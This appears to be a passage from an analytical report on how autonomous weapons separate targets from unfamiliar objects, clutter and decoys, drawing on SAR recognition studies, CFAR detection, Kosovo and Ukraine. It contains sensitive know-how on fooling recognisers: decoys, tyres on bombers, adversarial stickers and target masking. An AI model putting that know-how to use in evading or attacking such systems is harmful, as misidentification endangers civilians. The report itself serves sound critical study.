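With an AUROC of 0.88, four out of five vehicles labelled military here are civilian, although that score would be respectable in many papers. This happens because civilian vehicles vastly outnumber military ones, just as friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles in the Patriot case. Reducing the civilian share of vehicles labelled military to 5% would require an FPR95 of about 0.6%, or an AUROC of roughly 0.998.

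The choice of score often matters less than the network that supplies the features. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared four scores on several pretrained image networks. With ResNet-50, an older design, the AUROC was 0.60 for softmax, 0.65 for energy, 0.48 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.53 for nearest-neighbour distance. With CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.88 for all four scores, and the two distance scores, which had been the worst with ResNet-50, were the best.

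### Tests on radar images

Awais and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of unfamiliar classes. They used images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats from two public SAR collections, FUSARShip and OpenSARShip. Each time, they trained a classifier on two of the ship types and checked whether its scores could pick out the third. The table shows the AUROC for two of the scores.

| Ship type left out | Dataset | Softmax | Distance to nearest class average |
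|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo | FUSARShip | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Fishing | FUSARShip | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Tanker | FUSARShip | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Cargo | OpenSARShip | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Fishing | OpenSARShip | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Tanker | OpenSARShip | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Softmax scored below 0.5 in half of the cases, so the classifiers were often more confident about ship types missing from their training images than about familiar ones. Distance did better overall. It worked well for tankers in one dataset but was slightly worse than chance for them in the other.

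Even these figures overstate how well a weapon would perform. Awais and colleagues tested six pretrained networks, and each figure comes from the one that did best in that case. A weapon's designers would have to pick one network before they knew which ship the weapon would encounter.

Awais and colleagues also tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.52 in every case. They had expected this because they switched off parts of only the final layers, so the features entering those layers stayed the same.

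The table doesn't show that distance scores were also often close to useless for spotting ordinary mistakes, in which the classifier confused two types it had been trained on. A recogniser probably needs separate checks for ambiguity and unfamiliarity, because an object can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar, and vice versa.

Rainey and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, the Air Force and a contractor, tested nearest-neighbour distance on more varied inputs. They trained 50 copies of a network on simulated SAR images of ten military vehicles, adding heavy noise to help the networks work on real images. The table gives the range for the four copies they examined in detail, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of familiar images.

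| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images, similar angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images, steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | No shared classes |
| Random noise | 100% | No shared classes |

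The perfect scores at the bottom are encouraging, but the test was easy because photographs look nothing like radar images. The study included no unfamiliar vehicles, which would have been much harder to detect. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) added further vehicles to the same dataset so that researchers could test recognisers on unfamiliar vehicles, or "out-of-library confusers".

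The gap between easy and difficult unknowns is just as wide for ordinary photographs. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score based on how consistently an image-generating model responds when a picture is flipped, rotated or shifted. With CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, as the familiar data, the score detected pictures of faces with an AUROC of 0.999. The AUROC fell to 0.554 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, where the best of the 16 methods in the same comparison reached 0.83.

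*GEPC* also includes a radar test that treats open sea as familiar and any patch with a ship or a wake as unfamiliar. This is useful for finding ships but gives little evidence of whether a recogniser would notice a new type of ship.

### Why better scores won't solve the whole problem

Some of these errors are unavoidable. Suppose 20% of the images of a familiar military lorry are blurred, box-shaped patches, and so are 50% of the images of an unfamiliar farm trailer. If the system accepts such patches, it wrongly accepts half of the trailer images. If it rejects them, it wrongly rejects a fifth of the lorry images. More training data would make the estimates of these percentages more precise but wouldn't change the percentages themselves. Only a better sensor, a different view or some other source of information would reduce the errors.

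In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) proved that in several settings, including ones where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, a program that learns only from familiar data cannot come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data it might later meet. The difficulty is that the program has no examples of what it is supposed to reject. The result rules out a universal detector but not useful detectors for restricted problems, since the paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Any claim that a weapon can recognise "anything unfamiliar" should therefore come with a list of the things it was tested on.

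*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the more practical objection that these methods don't measure whether an object belongs to a class in the training data. Softmax and similar scores measure whether the classifier is uncertain between its classes, and distance scores measure whether the object's features are unusual. A familiar vehicle half-hidden by a wall may have unusual features and leave the classifier uncertain. The classifier may also confidently assign an unfamiliar vehicle to a known class because its features look ordinary.

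Part of the problem is the features a network learns. Training rewards it for separating the classes it has, so it may ignore everything that doesn't help with that. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently mislabels an aeroplane because it has some feature that separates cats from dogs. A network might similarly distinguish tanks from lorries by their tracks and ignore what is on top. It would then group a tracked excavator with the tanks, and no calculation on those features could tell them apart. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and outlier exposure don't remove this mismatch between separating known classes and detecting unfamiliar objects.

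That is a strong argument against relying on a classifier's own scores alone, but they can still help, since distance scores caught many of the unfamiliar tankers in FUSARShip. A second check should probably use different information, such as data from another sensor, the object's measured size, or the output of a separate model trained to describe familiar objects in full instead of just telling them apart.

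The most dangerous errors come from inputs that look familiar. A familiarity check might well have raised no warning about the Tornado jet that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, because the jet's flight matched the stored criteria for a missile. A classifier that has learned to recognise the background can also classify a new vehicle as familiar if it is parked in the kind of field shown in the training images. Deliberate deception, including adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer), aims to cause errors that a familiarity check would miss.

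Even a perfect familiarity score would not show whether an object is a lawful target. An army lorry and a lorry of the same model delivering food are equally familiar to the recogniser, which may label both correctly. But whether either is a lawful target depends on who is using it and what for.

### What abstention costs

A system that abstains avoids some mistakes but loses some correct answers. Rainey and colleagues published enough detail to count both. The most accurate of their four networks correctly labelled 1,173 of the 1,345 real radar images at similar angles and got 172 wrong. The familiarity score flagged 432 of the images. If the system had refused to label those, it would have avoided 96 errors and lost 336 correct answers. The other 76 errors would have remained among the 913 images it accepted.

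Abstention would therefore have cut the error rate from 12.8% to 8.3%, but it would have lost three and a half correct answers for each error avoided. The ratio was better for the least accurate network, which would have avoided 194 errors and lost 212 correct answers. That network would still have mislabelled nearly a quarter of the images it accepted.

Abstaining on flagged images would have worked very badly with the noise-free simulated images. For one network, the score flagged 1,238 of the 1,345 images, but the network had labelled 1,135 of those correctly, and it was more accurate on the flagged images than on the others. The images were unusual in a way that made them easier to classify.

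Rainey and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity is not a good proxy for poor performance. This is a sound warning against treating every flag as a likely error, but it is a little too pessimistic about the real radar images at similar angles. For all four networks, the error rate on those images was 10 to 24 percentage points lower for unflagged images than for flagged ones. A score can therefore be of some use in sorting individual images even if it is too crude to show whether a whole dataset is beyond a network's abilities.

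In the road example, with an AUROC of 0.88, a threshold strict enough to refuse 95% of the civilian vehicles would also refuse about half of the military ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each type of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an object is a valid target, W the harm from attacking it wrongly, and M the harm from letting a real target go. Attacking has the lower expected harm only if

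p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the probability p that the object is a valid target must exceed 0.99 before the system attacks. A lower threshold may be justified for a ship under missile attack than for a drone searching for vehicles near a town, because failing to stop a missile could kill the crew. However, the rule needs a trustworthy value for p, and softmax confidence does not provide one for unfamiliar objects. The law of war also sets limits that this kind of calculation cannot override.

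### What a weapon could do after abstaining

A weapon needs a next step for when its recogniser declines to classify something unfamiliar. The sensible step depends on how much time there is, whether the weapon can reach an operator, and whether it can safely wait. Stopping is not always enough, as it was not for the US Navy's drone boats in 2025.

If there is time, the weapon can hold fire and look again. Suppose the recogniser accepts 95% of familiar targets and 40% of unfamiliar vehicles on a single look, and the weapon attacks only if the recogniser accepts the object three times in a row. If the looks were independent, only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of unfamiliar vehicles would pass, while 0.95³, or 86%, of familiar targets would. But three images of an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a crane, taken from the same side are likely to produce the same mistake three times, so the share of unfamiliar vehicles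 that pass would stay close to 40%. A view from another angle or a different type of sensor helps more than extra frames of the same video.

A simpler precaution is also available for unfamiliar viewing angles. Shaya points out that a radar system records the angle at which it takes an image. It can therefore compare that angle with the closest one in the training images of each candidate vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This check doesn't require a better network, and it would have flagged the worst errors in Shaya's experiment. However, it doesn't protect against vehicles that are missing from the training data.

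The most obvious response is to pass doubtful cases to a person, but there can be many of them. In the road example with an AUROC of 0.88, the system would refuse 456 civilian vehicles and 5 military ones. At half a minute each, reviewing them would take an operator almost four hours. The operator also has to judge the object from an image that was difficult for the software, possibly under the same time pressure as the crews of the Patriot battery and the USS Vincennes.

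A more informative output than "unknown" would help the operator. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio have the recogniser return a set of possible labels, and the user chooses how often that set may omit the true one. With a set such as "tank or excavator", an operator knows what to look for. In their standard form, such guarantees hold only if the objects in the field resemble those used to calibrate the system, and the set cannot include the right label if the recogniser has no label for the object.

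A weapon cannot always wait for an operator to identify an unfamiliar object, because jamming may cut the link and a small drone cannot circle indefinitely. It therefore needs a default that works without help, such as leaving the object alone and returning to a safe area. A separate runtime monitor can enforce this default if the recogniser fails. For a weapon that searches for targets, the default should be not to attack. A missile defence system has no equally safe default, because an object it does not shoot at may be seconds from hitting the ship.

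## How can image processing separate targets from clutter?

Clutter means sensor returns from anything other than the target, such as terrain, sea and buildings. Software separates targets from clutter mostly by comparing each point in an image with its surroundings and reporting the points that are much brighter. This works well over an even background, but much less well on shorelines, in rough seas and near other objects. A separate classifier then identifies what was detected, and experiments show that some radar classifiers recognise vehicles partly by the ground around them.

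### Why one threshold fails

Each cell in a radar image records the strength of the echo from one small area. Waves, branches and walls reflect radar, and a metal roof can return a stronger echo than a tank. In infrared images, rocks and roads warmed by the sun can look as bright as an engine, while a parked vehicle may cool until it matches the ground.

The simplest detector reports every cell above a fixed threshold. If a cell contains many small reflectors, such as leaves or ripples, the power of its echo usually follows an exponential distribution. With an average power of μ, the probability that clutter alone exceeds a threshold T is

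P = exp(−T/μ)

For a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 over a calm sea, an engineer would set the threshold T at 9.2 times the sea's average echo strength. Over a forest that reflects ten times as strongly, the same threshold would be 0.92 times the forest's average, and 398,000 cells in every million would exceed it. A threshold that gave the forest the same false-alarm probability would be 92 times the sea's average, so the radar would miss a boat whose echo was 50 times as strong as the water's. A town would be harder still, because walls and roofs that reflect strongly are next to streets that reflect weakly.

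Even a small rise in the background can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. *An Investigation of CFAR Techniques for Airborne Radars* (Vrckovnik and Faubert, 1990), a Canadian defence research report, gives the example of a background that rises by 3 decibels, which doubles its power. By the formula above, a false-alarm probability of 1 in 100 million would become 1 in 10,000.

### A separate threshold for every cell

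Constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection adjusts the threshold to the local background. The standard version works as follows.

1. Pick a cell to test, and ignore its immediate neighbours, because a target's echo can spill into them.
2. Average the power of the cells a little further out, known as reference cells.
3. Multiply that average by a fixed factor, α.
4. Report a detection if the tested cell is stronger than the result, then move on to the next cell.

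If the factor is 12.5 and the reference cells average 2 units, the threshold is 25, so an echo of 30 units counts as a detection. In a forest where the reference cells average 20 units, the threshold is 250 and the same echo does not count.

The factor depends on the number of reference cells, N, and the false-alarm probability that the designers accept, P. If the clutter is exponential and has the same average everywhere in the window, then

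P = (1 + α/N)^(−N), which gives α = N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

The average power μ does not appear in either formula, so the false-alarm rate stays constant when the whole background gets brighter or darker. With 16 reference cells and a probability of 1 in 10,000,

α = 16 × (10,000^(1/16) − 1) ≈ 12.5

If the true average were known, a factor of 9.2 would be enough. The higher factor allows for error in estimating the average from only 16 cells.

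A constant false-alarm rate can still mean many false alarms. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an image of a million cells contains about 100 of them. The designers could lower the rate to 1 in a million, for which *Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983) gives a factor of 21.94. Each image would then contain about one false alarm, but the radar would miss more targets. For a target whose echo fluctuates and averages 20 times the clutter, the chance of detection on a single look would fall from 56% to 36%. Later stages can remove some false alarms, for example by discarding detections that do not reappear in the next image.

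### When the background is uneven

The calculation assumes that the reference cells contain only clutter, and that this clutter resembles the clutter in the tested cell. Another object in the reference cells breaks the first assumption. It raises the average and therefore the threshold, an effect known as target masking. Levanon's *Radar Principles* says that a strong interferer "captures" the threshold. With 16 cells and a factor of 21.94, each reference cell adds 21.94/16, or 1.37, times its own power to the threshold. If two vehicles with equally strong echoes are in each other's reference cells, the threshold for each is therefore at least 1.37 times its echo, and neither is detected, however strong the echoes are.

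The second assumption fails at a shoreline. Suppose the tested cell is on land, but half of its 16 reference cells are on a calm sea that reflects almost nothing. The estimated average is then about half what it should be, and the false-alarm probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If the tested cell instead contains a boat close to the shore, echoes from the land raise the threshold, and the radar may miss the boat.

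Clutter can also have heavy tails, meaning that very strong echoes are more common than the exponential formula predicts. Suppose 80% of the cells in a rough sea average 0.5 units and the other 20%, where waves are breaking, average 3 units. The overall average is 1 unit, so an engineer who assumed exponential clutter would set the threshold at 9.2 for a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. The breaking waves alone would then produce

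0.2 × exp(−9.2/3) ≈ 0.0093

or about 9,300 false alarms per million cells instead of 100. Measuring the average more accurately would not help, because the error lies in the assumed shape of the distribution.

To handle nearby objects and edges, Rohling ranks the reference cells from weakest to strongest and uses a single value about three quarters of the way up the list instead of the average. One strong neighbour ranks at the top and barely affects that value. Over an even background, this method is somewhat less sensitive than averaging. With 16 cells and a false-alarm probability of 1 in a million, the threshold has to be about 24% higher on average.

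Other remedies reduce one problem but worsen another. The "greatest-of" method splits the reference cells into two groups and uses the higher average, which limits false alarms on shorelines but hides more targets near other objects. "Smallest-of" uses the lower average and has the opposite effect. Vrckovnik and Faubert tested both methods and ordinary averaging on a simulated aircraft radar whose images contained a 60-decibel peak of ground echoes. To keep false alarms at 1 in 1,000, ordinary averaging needed a detection threshold of 7.7 times the average in plain noise and 31 times with the ground echoes. For smallest-of, the multiple rose from 15 to nearly 18,000, so it would have missed almost everything over quiet parts of the scene.

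### Learning what the background looks like

Instead of assuming a formula for the clutter, engineers can train a neural network on examples of it. Rouzoumka, Terreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders*, did this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. They trained it only on clutter and noise, so it rebuilds those well and rebuilds targets badly. The detection score is the squared difference between the input z and the rebuilt version ẑ:

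s(z) = ‖z − ẑ‖²

This is the same idea as a familiarity score for a target recogniser, except that the familiar data is the background and anything unfamiliar is a possible target.

The training and validation data were 15,000 simulated radar profiles, each showing how the echo's energy was spread across 16 speed bands. The threshold was set so that 1 in 100 of a further 5,000 clutter profiles exceeded it. The comparison included matched filters, which measure how closely an echo fits the expected pattern of a target. Some used the true statistics of the clutter, while "adaptive" ones estimated them from other samples.

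The autoencoder did best against the adaptive filters when the simulation combined heavy-tailed clutter with the radar's own electronic noise. In heavy-tailed clutter alone, it detected fewer weak targets than the best adaptive filter, so the paper's conclusion that the autoencoder "consistently outperforms traditional detection methods" is too strong.

*Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) added two recordings of real sea clutter from the South African coast. Its new autoencoder also used the phase of the echo, which contains information about movement. On the unprocessed recordings, the autoencoder did worse than the best adaptive filter at detecting targets with no speed towards or away from the radar, which are the hardest to tell from the sea. It improved after the researchers "whitened" the data, using neighbouring cells to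 even out the clutter's strength and remove its regular patterns. At most other speeds, it did better than the filter.

Combining the two detectors worked best. The researchers converted each score into a p-value, the probability that clutter alone would score at least as high, and calculated

S = −[w · log p_filter + (1 − w) · log p_autoencoder]

where w sets how much weight the filter receives. After whitening, the combination reached a detection rate of about 80% on one recording with a signal 1 to 2 decibels weaker than the filter needed alone, or roughly 20–35% less power. On the other recording, the gain was 0.5 to 1 decibel at intermediate detection rates.

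These gains are useful, but both studies allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in an image of a million cells. Much lower rates are hard to test this way. A threshold for 1 in 100 depends on the 50 highest scores among 5,000 clutter profiles, but a threshold for 1 in a million would need several million profiles. An autoencoder trained on one sea may also flag rougher water as a target, and the 2026 paper leaves adapting to slowly changing conditions for future work.

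### Recognising the field instead of the tank

Researchers have tested radar classifiers mainly on MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles that American defence researchers collected in the 1990s. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies in the field still use it.

In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointing down at 17° and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks score about 99%. But *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the background is the same in both sets, so a network can use it to identify the vehicle. Most of the public images come from a single grassy site, with the vehicle in the middle. If the grass around each type of vehicle looks slightly different, a network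 can learn to tell the vehicles apart by the grass.

Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues warned in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting the shared clutter. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it still identified over 40% of the vehicles, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks relied on the background. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. If v(S) is the network's score for the correct class when only the regions in S are visible, the credit for region i is

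φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (2 − |S|)! / 3!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set of regions that leaves out i. This is the average amount that region i adds to the score over all six orders in which the regions could be uncovered. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit, and in four of the eight networks it received more than the vehicle.

The networks relied on clutter partly because of its brightness. The contrast between vehicle and ground differed by vehicle type but followed nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues varied the clutter's brightness at random, the networks relied on the clutter less, though the larger networks still used its texture.

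### Masking, swapping and moving

The simplest check for this shortcut is to hide the vehicle. Shaya blacked out the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on the frames. The network correctly identified 73.3% of the vehicles from the frames alone.

Shaya repeated the check on ATRNet-STAR, the civilian-vehicle dataset used in the angle experiments. Liu and colleagues built it partly to overcome MSTAR's weaknesses, and it covers five scenes. The table gives the accuracy of networks that Shaya trained and tested on the same kind of input.

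| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

More varied scenes did not remove the shortcut. The 63.3% may be partly due to the dataset's creators assigning images to the training and test sets at random, so that two nearly identical views of a vehicle on the same patch of ground could end up in different sets.

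Another check is to change the background in the test images. Shaya reports that when Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from MSTAR images, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Geng and colleagues found that swapping in other clutter reduced accuracy to 50–60%. Belloni's classifier scored far below the 98.5% in the table because it had trained on complete images, whereas Shaya's had trained on images without the background. In MSTAR, the vehicle's own echo contains enough information to identify it, but training on images that include the ground does little to make a network rely on the vehicle alone.

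Testing at new sites is the most realistic check and gives the worst results. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR's two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on a factory, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on unused images from the training scenes but 22.8% on the new scenes. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors.

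But 30.8% is still very poor, so the background shortcut explains only part of the fall. The "vehicle only" images also contained some ground. Each showed a square 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle fitted in a box of 45 by 45 pixels, so about two thirds of the square was not vehicle. A tighter outline might help, but walls and trees can also hide part of the vehicle or change its echo.

Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, identified 79.2% of the MSTAR vehicles from the background alone, more than the network pretrained on ordinary photographs. In the new ATRNet-STAR scenes, it recognised only 16.8% of the vehicles from whole images. Shaya suggests pasting vehicles onto different backgrounds during training or penalising the network for attending to the ground, but has not tested whether either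 works at new sites.

### Finding an object, naming it and seeing who is nearby

A CFAR detection means only that one cell is much brighter than its surroundings, and an autoencoder's detection means that an echo is unlike the clutter in its training data. Either could come from a warship, a fishing boat or a buoy, and the classifier may still misidentify the object.

Neither step shows whether civilians are nearby. A detector built to find vehicles treats everything else as clutter, including people. A person usually reflects far less radar energy than a vehicle. Someone standing beside a tank may be in a cell that the detector ignores, or their echo may be too weak to pass the threshold, which the tank's echo has raised. The detector could miss an ambulance parked next to the tank for the same reasons.

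MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR label each image only with the vehicle it shows, so a classifier could get a perfect score on either without being able to detect bystanders. Checking for civilians is a separate task that needs its own detector and test images, and often a different sensor. Even then, an image that shows no people does not prove that nobody is there, since people may be inside a building or the vehicle itself.

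## How can a weapon tell a decoy or a disguised object from a real target?

A weapon can detect many decoys by comparing readings from sensors that measure different properties, checking whether an object's shape and heat make physical sense, and watching how it behaves. These checks help most when a trick that fools one of them does not fool the others. They do little against soldiers travelling in an ordinary civilian car, because the car is real. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can also make neural networks give absurd answers. One of the best published defences against this still fails on about a quarter of the images in a standard test.

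### Decoys, disguises and harmless objects

A decoy is an object made or altered so that the enemy mistakes it for a target. Attacking one wastes ammunition and may hurt people nearby. A disguise makes a real target look harmless or unrecognisable, so that the weapon does not attack it. A weapon may also attack a harmless object, such as a bus, even when nobody has tried to deceive it.

Reducing one of these errors can increase another. Suppose the enemy disguises its tanks as lorries. If engineers add lorry-like shapes to the target list, the weapon will find more of the disguised tanks, but it will also attack more real lorries. Requiring more evidence before each attack will spare more lorries but miss more disguised tanks.

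### Kosovo in 1999

All three problems arose in Kosovo, where NATO aircraft attacked Serbian forces during a 78-day bombing campaign. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes flying 28 missions there in an A-10 ground-attack aircraft. He saw more and more decoys as the war went on. Serbian troops also hid their tanks and drove from village to village in confiscated civilian cars, which NATO's rules forbade him to attack.

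On 8 April, an airborne radar detected a convoy of 50 vehicles. Haun flew over it and saw that it was a column of refugees. A drone's camera then showed a smaller convoy, which he identified by eye as armoured vehicles and attacked. Six days later, NATO aircraft bombed refugees near Djakovica after pilots mistook their vehicles for a military convoy, killing about 70 people. The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, later examined the attack.

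The effect of the decoys is still disputed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), American officials first estimated that NATO had hit 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, while a Serbian general admitted to losing 13 tanks. NATO's review later settled on 93. The article defends that figure, and its author had consulted for the US Air Force on the campaign.

The Independent breaks down the 181 reported strikes behind NATO's figure. Reviewers validated 93, attributed 19 to duplicate reports, found that nine had hit decoys, and could not confirm the other 60. If the validated strikes were all genuine, decoys accounted for between 5% and 38% of the reports, depending on what the 60 had hit. Early press coverage suggested a larger problem. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were wooden decoys, and Time's *Milosevic's Famous Cardboard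 Tank Trick* quoted a former NATO commander who said that the alliance had hit "a lot of dummy and deception targets".

NATO's method may also have missed some decoys. Reviewers validated a strike if at least one other source, such as cockpit video, supported the pilot's report. A decoy that fooled the pilot could look just as convincing on the video.

### Replicas and tyres in Ukraine

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Ukraine had an obvious interest in making this claim, but an American diplomat lent it some support by saying that Russia claimed to have hit more launchers than the United States had sent. Russia has also mixed cheap unarmed drones with armed ones in its air raids so that Ukraine's defenders waste missiles on the decoys.

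In 2023, satellite images showed car tyres on the wings of Russian Tu-95 bombers. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect against drones, but that NATO did not know whether they would have any effect. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Neither official gave test results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

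Abstention protects civilians from mistakes much better than it defeats disguises. A recogniser that was not trained on bombers covered in tyres might correctly flag one as unfamiliar and hold fire, but that is the result the bomber's owner wants.

### Comparing sensors

A camera records reflected light, an infrared sensor records heat, a radar records how strongly an object reflects radio waves, and lidar measures shape with laser pulses. A decoy that resembles a tank to one of these sensors may not resemble one to another, so combining their data, known as sensor fusion, can help a weapon tell the decoy from a real tank.

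Suppose a certain kind of decoy fools each of two sensors 20% of the time, and the weapon attacks only if both indicate a target. If the errors are independent, the decoy fools both sensors 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they always coincide, it fools both 20% of the time, and the second sensor adds no protection. In general, when each sensor has an error rate of p,

P(both fooled) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

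where ρ is the correlation between the errors. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide.

| Correlation, ρ | Decoys that fool both sensors, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

Requiring both sensors to agree also makes the weapon miss more real targets. If each sensor independently fails to recognise 10% of real tanks, the weapon will miss 1 − 0.9² = 19% of them. Attacking when either sensor indicates a target would reduce this to 1%, but the weapon would then attack 36% of the decoys, assuming the sensors' errors on decoys are also independent.

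If a weapon uses two sensors to identify targets, its designers should ask what could fool both at once. Fog can degrade a camera and an infrared sensor together. Two recognition programs trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and an enemy who knows which sensors a weapon carries can build a decoy to fool both. Designers will learn little about these shared failures from tests that try to fool one sensor at a time.

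### Checking shape and heat

Software can also check whether an object's measurements are consistent with its label. For a distant object,

length ≈ distance × angle

where the angle, in radians, is how much of the view the object takes up. An object that spans 0.002 radians at a distance of 3,500 metres is about 7 metres long, which is plausible for a tank. If a laser shows that it is only 1,750 metres away, it is 3.5 metres long and the label is probably wrong. A moving drone can also check for depth, because the sides of a solid object come into view as the drone passes, while a flat picture only changes its outline.

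Heat gives another clue. When an object of mass m absorbs an amount of heat Q, its average temperature rises by

ΔT = Q / (m · c)

where c is the specific heat of the material. Ten megajoules of sunshine would warm 40 tonnes of steel by about 0.5 °C, but would warm 200 kilograms of wood by about 29 °C. Real objects also lose heat, and their surfaces warm faster than their interiors, so the difference would be less dramatic. Still, a heavy vehicle and a light copy should warm and cool differently over the course of a day.

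Physical consistency checks can go wrong in bad weather or when part of the object is hidden. They can also pass a burnt-out tank, which has the right shape and weight but is no longer a threat. More importantly, they only detect fakes. If the recogniser mistakes a civilian lorry for an army lorry, the lorry passes every check because it is a real lorry.

### Watching what the object does

Behaviour can separate objects that look alike, though some behaviour tells an observer more than others. Suppose half of all real tanks in an area move within six hours, but only 2% of decoys do, perhaps because someone tows them. If real tanks and decoys are equally common, then

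P(real | it moves) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.02) ≈ 96%

P(real | it stays still) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.98) ≈ 34%

Movement is strong evidence that an object is not a decoy. Crews also park real tanks, so a lack of movement is only weak evidence that an object is a decoy.

Movement does not show that a vehicle is military. The refugees that the radar detected in Kosovo were moving, and Haun recognised them as refugees only by flying over for a closer look. Indirect clues can also mislead. On another mission, he inferred that a barn contained military vehicles because muddy tracks led to it from freshly dug earthworks. Eleven years later, he visited six of the places he had attacked. Witnesses confirmed his reports of targets he had identified by eye, but not his report of the barn.

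Watching an object to learn what it is also takes time. A drone that can circle for an hour may see a vehicle's engine warm up or people climb out, but a missile seconds from impact cannot wait for either.

### The turtle that became a rifle

A neural network can make mistakes that a person would not. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a turtle with a specially calculated pattern on its surface. People still saw a turtle, but Google's image classifier labelled it a rifle with around 90% certainty, even when the researchers rotated it, as Kwik (2024) recounts in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*

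The turtle was an adversarial example, an input altered to mislead a model. A simplified classifier shows why such inputs exist. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels, each weight is 0.02 or −0.02, and every pixel changes by 0.01, which is too little for a person to notice. If the changes are random, they mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.04. If they all push in the same direction, they move it by

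50,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 10

which could easily be enough to change the label. Real networks are more complicated but have a similar weakness. This is also why a network can cope well with dust or snow and still fail on a pattern that someone has designed to mislead it.

An enemy can put the pattern on the object itself, without access to the weapon's software. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes Matt Turek, an official at the Pentagon's research agency, warning that a sticker might make software misclassify a tank as a school bus. The opposite error would be worse for civilians. Kwik imagines an enemy near a busy market causing an autonomous weapon to classify handbags as rifles.

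### What the defences guarantee

Adversarial training prepares a network by showing it altered images along with their correct labels. At each step, the procedure searches for a small change that does as much damage as possible, then adjusts the network to resist it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's internal numbers, x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the change, ε is the largest change allowed, and L measures how wrong the answer is.

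Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reported one of the best results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their network classified 93.7% of normal images correctly. When a standard set of attacks could change each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, accuracy fell to 73.7%. They estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the altered images correctly, because some no longer clearly showed the original object. The 73.7% figure applies only to the attacks tested, and a better attack might lower it.

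Certified robustness provides a proof. In a common method called randomised smoothing, the software adds random noise to many copies of an image and chooses the label that wins most often. If the winning label has a share of at least p, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

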